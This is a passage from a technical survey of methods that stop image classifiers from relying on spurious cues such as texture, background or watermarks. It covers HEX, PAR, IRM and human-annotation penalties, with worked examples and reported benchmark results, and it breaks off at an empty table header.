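The target error can be high even when the divergence is zero. Suppose half of the source images show dogs and half show cats, but 90% of the target images show dogs. If the encodings have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source images will therefore predict "dog" for half of the target images and misclassify at least 40% of all target images. Wang, Ge and colleagues cite 2019 work showing that the theory doesn't guarantee generalisation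 and sometimes guarantees failure.

DANN also does not account for which features people use. It removes features that differ between the domains, which may include core features, and its domain loss does not penalise a misaligned feature that looks the same in both. Without target images, the side classifier can still learn to distinguish several source domains if every training image has a domain label.

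### Projecting texture out

*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) replaced domain labels with a side network that captures texture but little else. The side network is based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, an older computer vision tool that counts how often each pair of brightness levels occurs side by side.

A row of eight pixels that alternates between black and white has four black-to-white pairs of neighbours and three white-to-black pairs, reading from left to right. A row of four black pixels followed by four white ones has three black pairs, three white pairs and one black-to-white pair. The two rows contain equal amounts of black and white, but the matrices that count these pairs differ, so the matrix distinguishes fine stripes from a single edge. It doesn't record where the pairs occur, so it is a poor guide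 to an object's shape.

Counting has no useful gradient, so a network can't learn through it. Wang, He and colleagues therefore used a soft threshold,

$$s(a;\phi) = \min(\max(a - \phi,\, 0),\, 1)$$

where $a$ is a pixel's brightness and $\phi$ a threshold that training can adjust. They applied one set of thresholds to each pixel's brightness and another to its difference from the neighbouring pixel. Multiplying the results and adding them up over the image gives a matrix much like the original. They also reduced the usual 256 levels of brightness to 16, which keeps the matrix small.

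To check that this module ignores shape, they trained it to recognise digits from a mixture of four collections, then gave its output to a simple classifier. The classifier identified an image's collection 73.8% of the time (guessing would give 25%), but its digit only 16.1% of the time (guessing would give 10%). With an ordinary one-layer network in place of the module, the figures were 68.6% and 44.7%. The module had therefore kept very little information about the digits, even though it was trained to recognise them.

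The method, called HEX, then removes the texture module's contribution by projection. For each batch of images, the last layer produces scores $F_A$ from the main encoding and the texture together, and scores $F_G$ from the texture alone. HEX trains the network on what remains:

$$F_L = \big(I - F_G (F_G^{T} F_G)^{-1} F_G^{T}\big) F_A$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a batch of two images and a single score, let $F_G = (1, 1)$ and $F_A = (3, 1)$. Then $F_G^{T} F_G = 2$ and $F_G^{T} F_A = 3 + 1 = 4$, so the best prediction of $F_A$ from the texture scores is $4/2 = 2$ times $F_G$, or $(2, 2)$. Subtracting this leaves

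$$F_L = (3, 1) - (2, 2) = (1, -1)$$

which is at right angles to $F_G$. The result is the residual of a linear regression, the part of the scores that the texture scores can't explain. At test time, the network fills the texture module's place with zeros and uses the main encoding alone.

The matrix $F_G^{T} F_G$ has an inverse only if the batch contains at least as many images as there are classes, which is inconvenient for ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Perfect correlation between texture and shape causes a more basic problem. If texture separates the classes completely, the texture scores might be $(1, -1)$ and the combined scores $(3, -3)$, and the projection reduces the combined scores to $(0, 0)$. This removes the evidence from shape as well as texture, because the two coincide in these images.

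Wang, He and colleagues warn that during training the texture module could learn "garbage information", making the texture scores useless. The projection would then remove nothing that matters, and HEX would become the ordinary network again. Adding a loss that forces the texture scores to predict the label should prevent this, but it made no significant difference on their synthetic data.

### Facial expressions with correlated backgrounds

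Wang, He and colleagues tested HEX on drawings of six animated characters showing seven expressions, with more than 1,000 images for each pair of character and expression. They added one of seven backgrounds to each image and converted the results to greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. The background correlated with the expression at one of ten strengths in the training and validation sets, but was independent of it in the test set.

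Most methods did well when the correlation was weak but lost accuracy as it grew. HEX stayed relatively stable, as did a version that used gradient reversal instead of the projection. When the researchers replaced the texture module with an ordinary layer, accuracy fell faster. Their explanation is that an ordinary layer also learns the expression, which the projection then removes. The module's restricted design therefore seems to matter as well as the projection.

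They chose each model by its accuracy on validation images, which had the same misleading backgrounds as the training images. The test domain therefore did not influence the choice, unlike in some of the experiments on Colored MNIST and random convolutions. But the backgrounds were artificial and the images tiny, so the result is weak evidence about scenery in full-size photographs.

On PACS, HEX with AlexNet averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on cartoons but only 2.3 on sketches, where one would expect the largest gain because sketches have almost no texture. HEX was also hard to train on PACS, so the researchers had to fine-tune AlexNet normally first and then apply HEX to the top classifier alone, which leaves any texture in the lower layers in place. On the Office collection of everyday objects, HEX did worse than ordinary training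 in two of three tests.

### A side classifier for every patch

Patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), which Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-Sketch, defines misaligned features by their size. A small patch of fur or blue water may predict the label, but they argue that a classifier should rely on the structure of the whole object.

An early layer of a convolutional network describes each location in the image with a short list of numbers, and those numbers depend only on a small patch around the location. PAR puts the same side classifier at every location and asks it to predict the image's label from that one list. Let $g$ be the early layer with parameters $\delta$, $f$ the rest of the network with parameters $\theta$, and $h$ the side classifier with parameters $\phi$. For $m$ locations, the main network minimises

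$$\min_{\delta,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(g(x;\delta);\theta), y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(h(g(x;\delta)_j;\phi), y\big)\Big]$$

and the side classifier minimises

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(h(g(x;\delta)_j;\phi), y\big)\Big]$$

The side classifier and the main network both use the class label, but the side classifier's small view keeps it from learning the same rule as the main network. Sharing one set of parameters across locations saves computation and helps the side classifier find a predictive pattern wherever it appears. The researchers first train a network in the ordinary way and then add the penalty, an order they found important for larger networks such as AlexNet and ResNet.

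PAR was tested on PACS and ImageNet-Sketch with AlexNet, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. For CIFAR-10, only the test images were changed, by removing the colour, inverting it or applying one of two filters.

| Test | Ordinary training | DANN | HEX | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, average of four domains | 67.03% | not tested | 70.18% | 71.30% |
| PACS, sketches only | 54.0% | not tested | 56.3% | 62.6% |
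| Perturbed CIFAR-10, average | 63.9% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, first guess correct | 12.04% | 13.60% | 12.92% | 13.06% |

DANN had the advantage of training on unlabelled target images. This helped on ImageNet-Sketch, but on perturbed CIFAR-10 DANN did worse than ordinary training, mostly because it lost almost ten points on one of the filters.

PAR's gain on PACS is largest for sketches, as expected of a method that suppresses colour and texture. Its accuracy on sketches is still well below the 69.7% that random convolutions reached with the same kind of network. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the baseline of 67.03% comes from the 2017 paper that introduced PACS, and Wang, Ge and colleagues put the improvement over AlexNet at only 2% in their text. When they adopted the data split, augmentation and training schedule of a competing method called Jigen, PAR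 averaged 73.05% and Jigen 73.38%.

The one-point rise on ImageNet-Sketch is the net result of larger changes in both directions. PAR correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the ordinary AlexNet got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 that AlexNet got right. Some of the new correct answers fit the theory. The ordinary network had classified a stethoscope as a hook, presumably because of its curve, and an Afghan hound as a mop. The losses included keyboards with missing keys, which PAR classified as crossword puzzles. These are chosen examples, so they illustrate what the penalty can do but don't show that it accounts for most of the 1,617.

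An encoder may also keep the local cue in a form that the side classifier cannot detect. PAR's basic side classifier is a single layer that computes weighted sums. Suppose two numbers in the encoding are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the class depends on whether they are equal. No weighted sum of the two predicts the class, but later layers of the network can still compute it. A three-layer side classifier could detect such a code. The variant that used one averaged 66.5% on perturbed CIFAR-10 and 71.10% on PACS, about the same as the basic version, so either encoders rarely hid the cue this way or the stronger side classifier did not prevent it.

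Developers also have little guidance on which variant of PAR to choose. One variant enlarges the patches, and another applies the penalty to the second layer. The second-layer variant was best on PACS, with 72.08%, but scored 62.9% on perturbed CIFAR-10, below ordinary training. Wang, Ge and colleagues leave the choice to the user, based on their understanding of the problem, and acknowledge that PAR can reduce accuracy in the source domain when local patterns do indicate the class.

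### Independence from a biased network

Bahng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, use a complete second network instead of a small side classifier. The second network in their method, ReBias, is designed to favour the misaligned features. For texture, its filters cover only small patches, so it can't detect the outline of an object.

ReBias then penalises the main network for depending statistically on the biased one. The measure it uses, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), compares which images each network represents as similar. It is high if the two networks group the images in the same way and zero if their representations are independent. Let $f$ be the main network, $g$ the biased one, and $L$ the usual classification loss. Training solves

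$$\min_{f} \Big\{ L(f) + \lambda \max_{g} \big[\mathrm{HSIC}(f, g) - \lambda_g L(g)\big] \Big\}$$

so the biased network tries both to classify the images and to imitate the main network, while the main network tries to move away from it. Because HSIC can detect nonlinear relations, it covers dependence that a linear projection such as HEX's would miss.

If both networks predict the label well, however, their representations can't be fully independent, and shouldn't be, because both must contain information about the label. The weight $\lambda$ has to be small enough to allow this shared information, and a developer can't determine from the training images alone how much of the dependence comes from the label and how much from texture.

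### Muting the features that dominate a prediction

The methods described so far require someone to name the misaligned feature or label the domains. Representation self-challenging (RSC), from *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang and colleagues, 2020), instead assumes that a network relies too heavily on whichever features currently dominate its predictions. At each training step, it performs these operations:

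1. It computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each feature in the encoding.
2. It sets a fixed share of the features, those with the largest gradients, to zero.
3. It classifies the image again using the remaining features, and updates the network with the resulting loss.

In the earlier Waterbirds example, the bird feature has weight 1 and the background feature has weight 2. A waterbird on water scores $1 + 2 = 3$. The logistic gradient then contains the factor $1/(1 + e^{3}) \approx 0.05$, so the bird feature's weight barely grows. RSC directly counters this gradient starvation by muting the background feature, which has the larger weight and hence the larger gradient. The score drops to 1, the factor rises to $1/(1 + e) \approx 0.27$, and the bird feature's weight grows almost six times as fast.

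But RSC has no information about which feature is the core one, the bird or the background. Once the bird's weight exceeds the background's, it mutes the bird and strengthens the background. In this example the two weights end up about equal, so a waterbird on land gets a score near zero. RSC is therefore better at spreading a network's reliance over several features than at removing a particular one. Spreading can be enough if most of the features are core, but not if several cues mislead together, as in UrbanCars.

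*The Two Dimensions of Worst-Case Training* (2022), by Zeyi Huang and colleagues, extends the idea. Their method, W2D, mutes the dominant features and also emphasises the images with the highest losses. Like the reweighting methods, it can therefore put too much emphasis on mislabelled images.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which did well on both of Lin and colleagues' datasets, comes from Arjovsky and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It requires a single classifier $C$ to be the best one in every training environment:

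$$\min_{E,\,C} \sum_{k} R_k(C \circ E) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ minimises } R_k(\,\cdot \circ E) \text{ for every } k$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss in environment $k$ and $C \circ E$ is the whole network. DANN asks for encodings that look alike across domains, whereas IRM asks only that they have the same relation to the label. A change in the proportion of easy and difficult images, for example, need not violate this requirement.

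In Lin and colleagues' Colored MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. The best logistic classifier gives a weight of $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ to a cue that is right with probability $p$. The weight for shape is 1.10 in both environments, but the weight for colour is 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second. An encoder that keeps only shape therefore meets the condition, unlike one that keeps only colour.

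The exact problem is difficult to solve because it contains another optimisation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version fixes the classifier as a multiplier $w = 1$ on the network's output and penalises any environment in which changing the multiplier would reduce the loss:

$$\min_{E} \sum_{k} \Big[ R_k(E) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_k(w \cdot E)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

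The penalty can be small even for a clearly unstable cue. If a network gives colour the weight that best fits both environments combined, 1.73, the squared gradient is only about 0.0075 in each. The colour rule's average loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 for the shape rule to have the lower total of loss and weighted penalty. With a smaller value, a developer could run IRM on suitable data and still get a network that relies on colour.

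Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when IRM fails even at its optimum. In their model, the core features have the same distribution for each label in every environment, while the distribution of the other features shifts. For linear classifiers, IRM recovers the best rule based on the core features if there are more environments than changing features and the environments differ in enough ways. With too few environments, a rule that uses the changing features can satisfy IRM's invariance condition with a lower training loss, so IRM will select it.

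Two unstable features can have a sum that looks stable across two environments. Suppose the features average $3y$ and $y$ in the first environment and $y$ and $3y$ in the second, with the same random noise in each. Their sum averages $4y$ in both environments, so the same classifier is best for it in both. In a target domain where each feature averages $-2y$, the sum averages $-4y$ and the classifier is nearly always wrong. A third environment where both features average $y$ would reveal this instability, because the sum would average only $2y$ there.

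Rosenfeld and his co-authors found a more serious problem for nonlinear encoders, which include all deep networks. An encoder can almost perfectly satisfy IRM's practical objective in training and still behave much like an ordinarily trained one on most images from a sufficiently different domain. It does this by using only the core features in the regions where training images lie and the other features everywhere else. The theory shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Even so, a low penalty doesn't guarantee robustness, because even many environments may leave most possible images untested.

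### Worst-case training with a side classifier

Wang, Huang and colleagues combined worst-case training with a penalty on the encoder. Their algorithm repeats the following steps for each training image:

1. Tag the original image with a 0.
2. Find the altered version on which the network has the highest loss, and tag it with a 1.
3. Train the side classifier to tell from the encoding whether an image has the tag 0 or 1.
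4. Train the main network on the original and then on the altered version, to predict the class and defeat the side classifier.

The tags serve the same purpose as DANN's domain labels. The algorithm doesn't need target images because it creates a second domain by altering the source images. It then tries to make the two domains indistinguishable to the classifier. Both contain the same objects in the same proportions, which avoids the problem of the cats and dogs.

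In the published formulas, the side classifier is trained to predict the tag, but the main network's penalty in step 4 compares that classifier's output with the class label. Presumably both should use the tag, as in DANN.

This penalty is also less closely tied to the error bound than worst-case training is. In their appendix, Wang, Huang and colleagues apply the separability condition to the encoding instead of the image, and note that it can't hold for an arbitrary encoder. They then derive an upper limit on $c(\theta)$ that rises with the error of the misaligned rule. But training is meant to raise that rule's loss, which would also raise the limit. The penalty still makes intuitive sense without the derivation, because if the encoding does not change with the misaligned features, changing them can't spoil a correct answer. However, defeating one side classifier on the source images is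 not enough to show that the encoding is unaffected by those features.

They tested the combination on the same nine ImageNet classes used for worst-case training. The second column of this table gives more weight to photographs with unusual texture.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Unusual texture weighted | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 41.1 | 61.40 |
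| Stylised images | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 40.5 | 60.03 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 41.8 | 63.45 |
| Worst-case training alone | 92.5 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 63.83 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 91.7 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 64.38 |
| Penalty alone | 93.1 | 92.2 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 64.45 |
| Combination | 93.3 | 92.0 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 64.53 |

The combination has the highest average, but it leads the penalty alone by only 0.08 points, and the published results have no error bars. The penalty alone beats the combination on two of the four tests, and AugMix scores highest on ImageNet-A, 1.9 points above the combination. Repeating the training from other starting values could easily reorder the top three. The gain of about three points over ordinary training is more likely to be real, since it appears on all four tests, but AugMix gains almost as much without a side classifier.

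Averaging these tests also obscures what each one measures. Two use ordinary photographs and largely duplicate each other. ImageNet-Sketch tests a new domain most directly. On that test, the combination scores 2.1 points higher than ordinary training, but worst-case training alone accounts for 1.9 of those points.

### Whether the combination needs prior knowledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues write that their combined method "forgoes the requirement of prior knowledge", but elsewhere in the paper they call such knowledge unavoidable. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the first refers to a narrower kind of knowledge.

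Unlike HEX and PAR, the algorithm doesn't require anyone to design a side network for texture or small patches. But someone has to choose the alterations in step 2, and this choice defines the misaligned features. In the ImageNet experiment, the researchers based the choice on prior knowledge about both networks and people. They altered the frequency content of the images over several ranges because they had found earlier that networks use high-frequency detail that people can hardly see.

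For satellite images or stained tissue, the same alterations could suppress core features, and the algorithm would not detect the mistake. Lin and colleagues' pair of identical datasets shows that no method can avoid this problem in general. If a method succeeds on one of them with only images and labels, some choice in its design must therefore have favoured the right answer.

### A penalty on where the network looks

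*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have very few. The few pictures of a rare class often share a setting. If nearly all the speedboats are on open sea, a classifier can easily learn to recognise them by the sea, and there are hardly any pictures of speedboats elsewhere to correct this.

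Their penalty acts on class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to the score of a class. The map $M_c$ for a class $c$ is a sum of the network's feature maps, with weights specific to that class. Wan and colleagues scale the map so that its values add up to 1, so it shows how the evidence is distributed over the image.

They first compared a network trained on the full CIFAR-100 with one trained on an unbalanced version. The two networks' maps were very similar for common classes but considerably less so for rare ones. For images of rare classes, the unbalanced network's map was closer to the fully trained network's when it was computed for the common class rated most likely, rather than for the correct class. A network trained on few images of speedboats may therefore locate a speedboat better using the map for a more common class.

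The training method uses these borrowed maps as a teacher. For an image of a rare class $y$, it takes the maps of several likely common classes and combines them into one map $M_T$. It gives more weight to maps that are smooth and concentrated in a small area. The penalty is

$$\frac{100}{n_y}\, \lVert M_y - M_T \rVert^2$$

where $n_y$ is the number of training images in the class, for classes with fewer than 100. A class with 10 images gets a factor of 10 and a class with 50 gets a factor of 2. The method adds this penalty to the ordinary loss with a further adjustable weight. The teacher comes from the network itself, so nobody has to mark the objects by hand.

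Wan and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong methods for unbalanced data. It is less certain that the penalty removes shortcuts. A smooth, compact map can cover a patch of sea as easily as a boat, and the network may also rely on water to recognise the common classes most similar to a speedboat. The fully trained network is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on large, balanced collections use backgrounds too.

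The tests also involve a different kind of change from the one between photographs and sketches. Wan and colleagues assume that the images of each class have the same distribution in training and testing, and that only the class proportions differ. Speedboats in the test set are therefore on open sea about as often as speedboats in general. Better accuracy here may mean that the network has stopped overfitting to a handful of pictures, but nobody has yet tested whether it would recognise a speedboat on a trailer.

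## Training with human marks of what matters in an image

HEX, PAR and similar methods apply one rule to every image, such as "ignore texture". Some misaligned features, such as a watermark in the corner of a horse photograph, don't fit such a rule. The watermark is easy to point at, but a developer would have to know about it before designing a side classifier to catch it. People can instead mark the relevant or irrelevant parts of individual images, and training can penalise the network for using the irrelevant parts.

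### A penalty on gradients in marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a network for responding to pixels that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Their mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. If $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for image $n$, training minimises

$$\sum_n -\log p_{n,y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

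The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term contains the input gradient, which many importance maps also use. The mask removes unmarked pixels, so the term penalizes the network only for responding to pixels the annotator marked.

Suppose the bird and the background are each a single pixel with the value 1. The earlier network gives them weights of 1 and 2, so the score for "waterbird" is 3 and its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.953$. With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty is $(1-2p)$ times a pixel's weight, which gives −0.91 for the bird and −1.81 for the background. The mask is 0 for the bird and 1 for the background, so the penalty is $\lambda_1 \times (-1.81)^2 \approx 3.28\,\lambda_1$. Weights of 3 and 0 would give the same score and classification loss but no penalty, so training with the mask favors them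 over weights of 1 and 2.

The network can also reduce this penalty by becoming less confident, because $1-2p$ is zero when $p$ is 0.5. The classification loss encourages confidence, so the result depends on $\lambda_1$. A validation set with the same misleading cue doesn't help choose $\lambda_1$, because a network scores higher on it by using the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms about equally large.

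They considered rewarding large gradients in relevant regions instead, but a confident network may rightly have small gradients there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because marks can be imprecise.

Their main image test used handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A small network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when it trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares in every training image restored accuracy to that level. In an even simpler task with two valid rules, ordinary training always learned the same one. Teaching the network the other rule required marks on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch contained some of them.

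When there are no human marks, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking the pixels with its largest gradients as irrelevant, training another, and repeating the process. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, the second network did not use the squares, although some later networks used them again.

### An expert corrects a plant classifier

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the penalty to a real fault. The images showed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus, on a nutrient jelly called agar. A hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths at each pixel, including some that people can't see. A network trained on these images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and diseased leaves), which seemed suspiciously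 high for such a difficult task.

Importance maps showed that the network recognised diseased samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently. A plant physiologist decided from the maps that the network should never rely on the background, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network. They penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

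They had no test images without the misleading agar, so they painted over the background of the existing ones with an average colour.

| Background of the test images | Ordinary training | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the correction, the network scored four points lower where the agar was still informative and 6 to 32 points higher where it was not. This is good evidence that the correction made the network depend less on the agar. It is weaker evidence of robustness to new domains, because the leaves came from the same experiment and a flat background is itself unusual.

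Correction only partly worked on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. Their explanation is that the hyperspectral images contain more information about the disease in the leaf itself, mostly at wavelengths colour photographs lack. A penalty can discourage a network from using one cue, but it also needs another cue it can learn.

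The same marks can guide changes to the training images. Schramowski and colleagues copied pictures of clothes that had a misleading patch in one corner, randomised the patch and kept the label. Adding one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the gradient penalty.

### Collecting importance maps with a game

Marking what is irrelevant works when the fault is known. For a broader guide to what people use, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected maps of relevant regions through an online game called ClickMe. A round goes as follows:

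1. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it.
2. The player paints over the parts that are most informative for recognising the object.
3. A neural network sees only the painted parts, widened to roughly double the size, and tries to name the object.
4. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Faster recognition earns more points.

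The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. They tended to paint the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles. To check that these parts matter to people, the researchers flashed partly hidden pictures to 120 other participants, who had to decide quickly whether each showed an animal. Participants who saw the parts chosen in ClickMe reached their best performance once 6% of the picture's pixels were visible. When the visible parts were instead chosen using maps of where people look when they have no task, participants needed the whole picture to reach their best performance.

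Linsley and colleagues then built an attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's response at each location, and trained it to match the maps. On held-out ClickMe images, a standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 63.7%. Adding the module reduced this to 53.9%, and training the module to match the maps reduced it to 49.3%, so most of the improvement came from the module. Boxes drawn around the objects were less useful than the detailed maps, and applying the maps directly to an ordinary ResNet-50's features did not help.

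### Harmonization

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe maps without a special module. They first compared 84 existing networks with people and found that, among the more accurate ones, agreement with the human maps fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. Only half of the networks matched the human maps better than a single average map did, and that average map mostly favours the centre of the picture.

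Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a loss for the difference between the network's gradient map $g$ and the human map $\phi$:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\rVert_2$$

$P_i$ produces progressively smaller and blurrier versions of a map at $N$ scales, so the maps must match in broad regions as well as details. The function $z$ shifts and rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0. For example, $z$ turns a map with the values 4, 2, 1 and 1 into 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, and the plus sign turns those into 1.63, 0, 0 and 0. A map with values ten times as large gives the same result, so the loss compares only the maps' patterns. The loss also ignores differences between regions of below-average importance, so the network can still use the background a little.

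Harmonization raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level at which people agree with one another, and improved its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. ResNet-50 and VGG16 improved similarly, while EfficientNet's agreement rose a lot but its accuracy hardly improved. So matching human maps need not reduce accuracy, even though the more accurate networks in the survey matched them less well.

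Agreement rose partly because Fel and colleagues measured it with the same kind of gradient map that they had trained the networks to produce. In a more independent check, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although nobody had trained it to.

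The accuracy figures come from ImageNet, where the background often predicts the label. They can't show whether harmonized networks rely less on shortcuts or do better in a new domain.

### The cost of marks and disagreements about them

The ClickMe maps took at most about 920 hours of painting, at seven seconds or less per round, and they cover less than a sixth of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures. Fel and colleagues used only the classification loss to train on the rest. Medical marks cost more per image because they need an expert. Schramowski and colleagues avoided most of this cost because one judgement, that the background never matters, applied to every leaf. They leave open how many corrections a network needs when each image requires its own.

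People also disagree about what matters. When Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players into two random halves, the halves' maps had an average rank correlation of 0.66. The harmonized transformer's score of 72.6% is relative to this figure, so its actual correlation with the human maps was about 0.48. Each image had only 2.4 maps on average, and some of the disagreement may come from haste or chance rather than a real difference in what players use.

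One could account for disagreement among annotators by replacing each 0 or 1 in the gradient penalty's mask $A$ with the share of annotators who call that pixel irrelevant. Ross and colleagues suggest this kind of weighting for future work. If three out of four annotators call a pixel irrelevant, its value in $A$ is 0.75, and the penalty on it is $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ times the full penalty.

What gets marked depends as much on the instructions as on the annotators. ClickMe players painted the most informative parts, such as a dog's face, whereas an outline of the whole dog also includes its legs and tail. Penalising everything outside the face would suppress core features that the network may need when the face is hidden.

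### Marks supplied by other models

Recent image models can draw many of these outlines automatically. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a test of GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever object a text prompt names. On 12,419 ImageNet photographs, its outlines had an average intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover) of 0.93 with the masks supplied with the dataset. For common objects in ordinary photographs, obtaining outlines may no longer be a serious obstacle. Roder and Schweighofer needed only a few hundred hand-marked images to train their own detector for background swapping.

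An outline can be accurate but surround the wrong thing. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of dogs for which the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose outlining tool, mainly picked out the surroundings. When they blurred everything outside the masks, five classifiers were all more accurate with masks from a network they had trained for the task than with the tool's masks.

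Their method, ALIGN, trains this masking network alongside the classifier. The network looks for a small, smooth region that makes the classifier confident of the correct label when visible and unsure when hidden. The classifier learns to make its importance map match that region. Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN in new domains using Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures and VLCS, which combines four photo collections. They report that ALIGN was more accurate than six other methods on both datasets, in the source domains as well as the new ones.

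However, ALIGN uses no human marks, and blue water could satisfy the masking network's objective as well as a sea turtle does. The classifier also trains alone at first, so it may already rely on the water when the masking network starts learning from the classifier. The results on new camera locations suggest that this did not happen often enough to cancel the benefit, but the objective does not prevent it.

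A large vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can replace the expert in Schramowski and colleagues' procedure. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) divides a classifier's importance map into segments and uses such a model to identify which are spurious. The outcome depends on whether the model can recognise what the expert would. It would probably recognise that a watermark is irrelevant, but it is harder to recognise that agar is irrelevant to a leaf disease. The model may also have shortcuts of its own.

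Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, compared marks from two sources, the object masks that came with each dataset and regions derived from CLIP. CAMAL takes the average importance $\alpha$ inside the object and $\beta$ outside it, and adds $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the classification loss. This table shows the results for breeds of cats and dogs.

| Network | Overlap with object, dataset masks | Overlap with object, CLIP regions | Accuracy, dataset masks | Accuracy, CLIP regions |
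|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 2.5% | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 71.3% | 3.8% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| EfficientNet | 71.3% | 4.4% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| ViT | 80.2% | 3.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| SwinV2 | 73.2% | 5.1% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| MaxViT | 74.0% | 4.8% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

Training with the dataset masks greatly improved the maps, but four of the six networks were slightly less accurate than when trained with CLIP's regions. A network could hardly classify 90% of these animals correctly without using the pixels that show them, so the maps that barely overlap the animals probably fail to show what the network used. Hundal and colleagues found further support for this when they removed the pixels that the maps ranked highest. Confidence fell much more slowly in the networks trained with CLIP's regions than in those trained with the masks.

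CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, though not always by a significant margin. The training and test images came from the same collections, so the gains are weak evidence of how well CAMAL would work on new domains.

### Better predictions without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks that generalise better also have better saliency maps. They built two X-ray tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, and an image's collection predicted the diagnosis in 90% of the training images. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient predicted the diagnosis in the same way. The researchers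 reversed both links in the test images.

The marks for pneumonia were boxes drawn around the affected areas. For the heart, the researchers used one circle that cut off the edges of every image, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders. They compared ordinary training with five methods:

- Scrambled training shuffles the pixels outside the mark in every training image.
- ActDiff shows the network each image with and without scrambling, and penalises differences between the two encodings.
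- The adversarial method uses a side classifier, as in DANN, to make the two encodings hard to tell apart.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mark, using the difference between the two classes' scores.
- The last method is Ross and colleagues' penalty.

The table gives averages over ten runs. An AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, means the network tends to rank healthy patients as sicker than ill ones.

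| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap of map and mark | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap of map and mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
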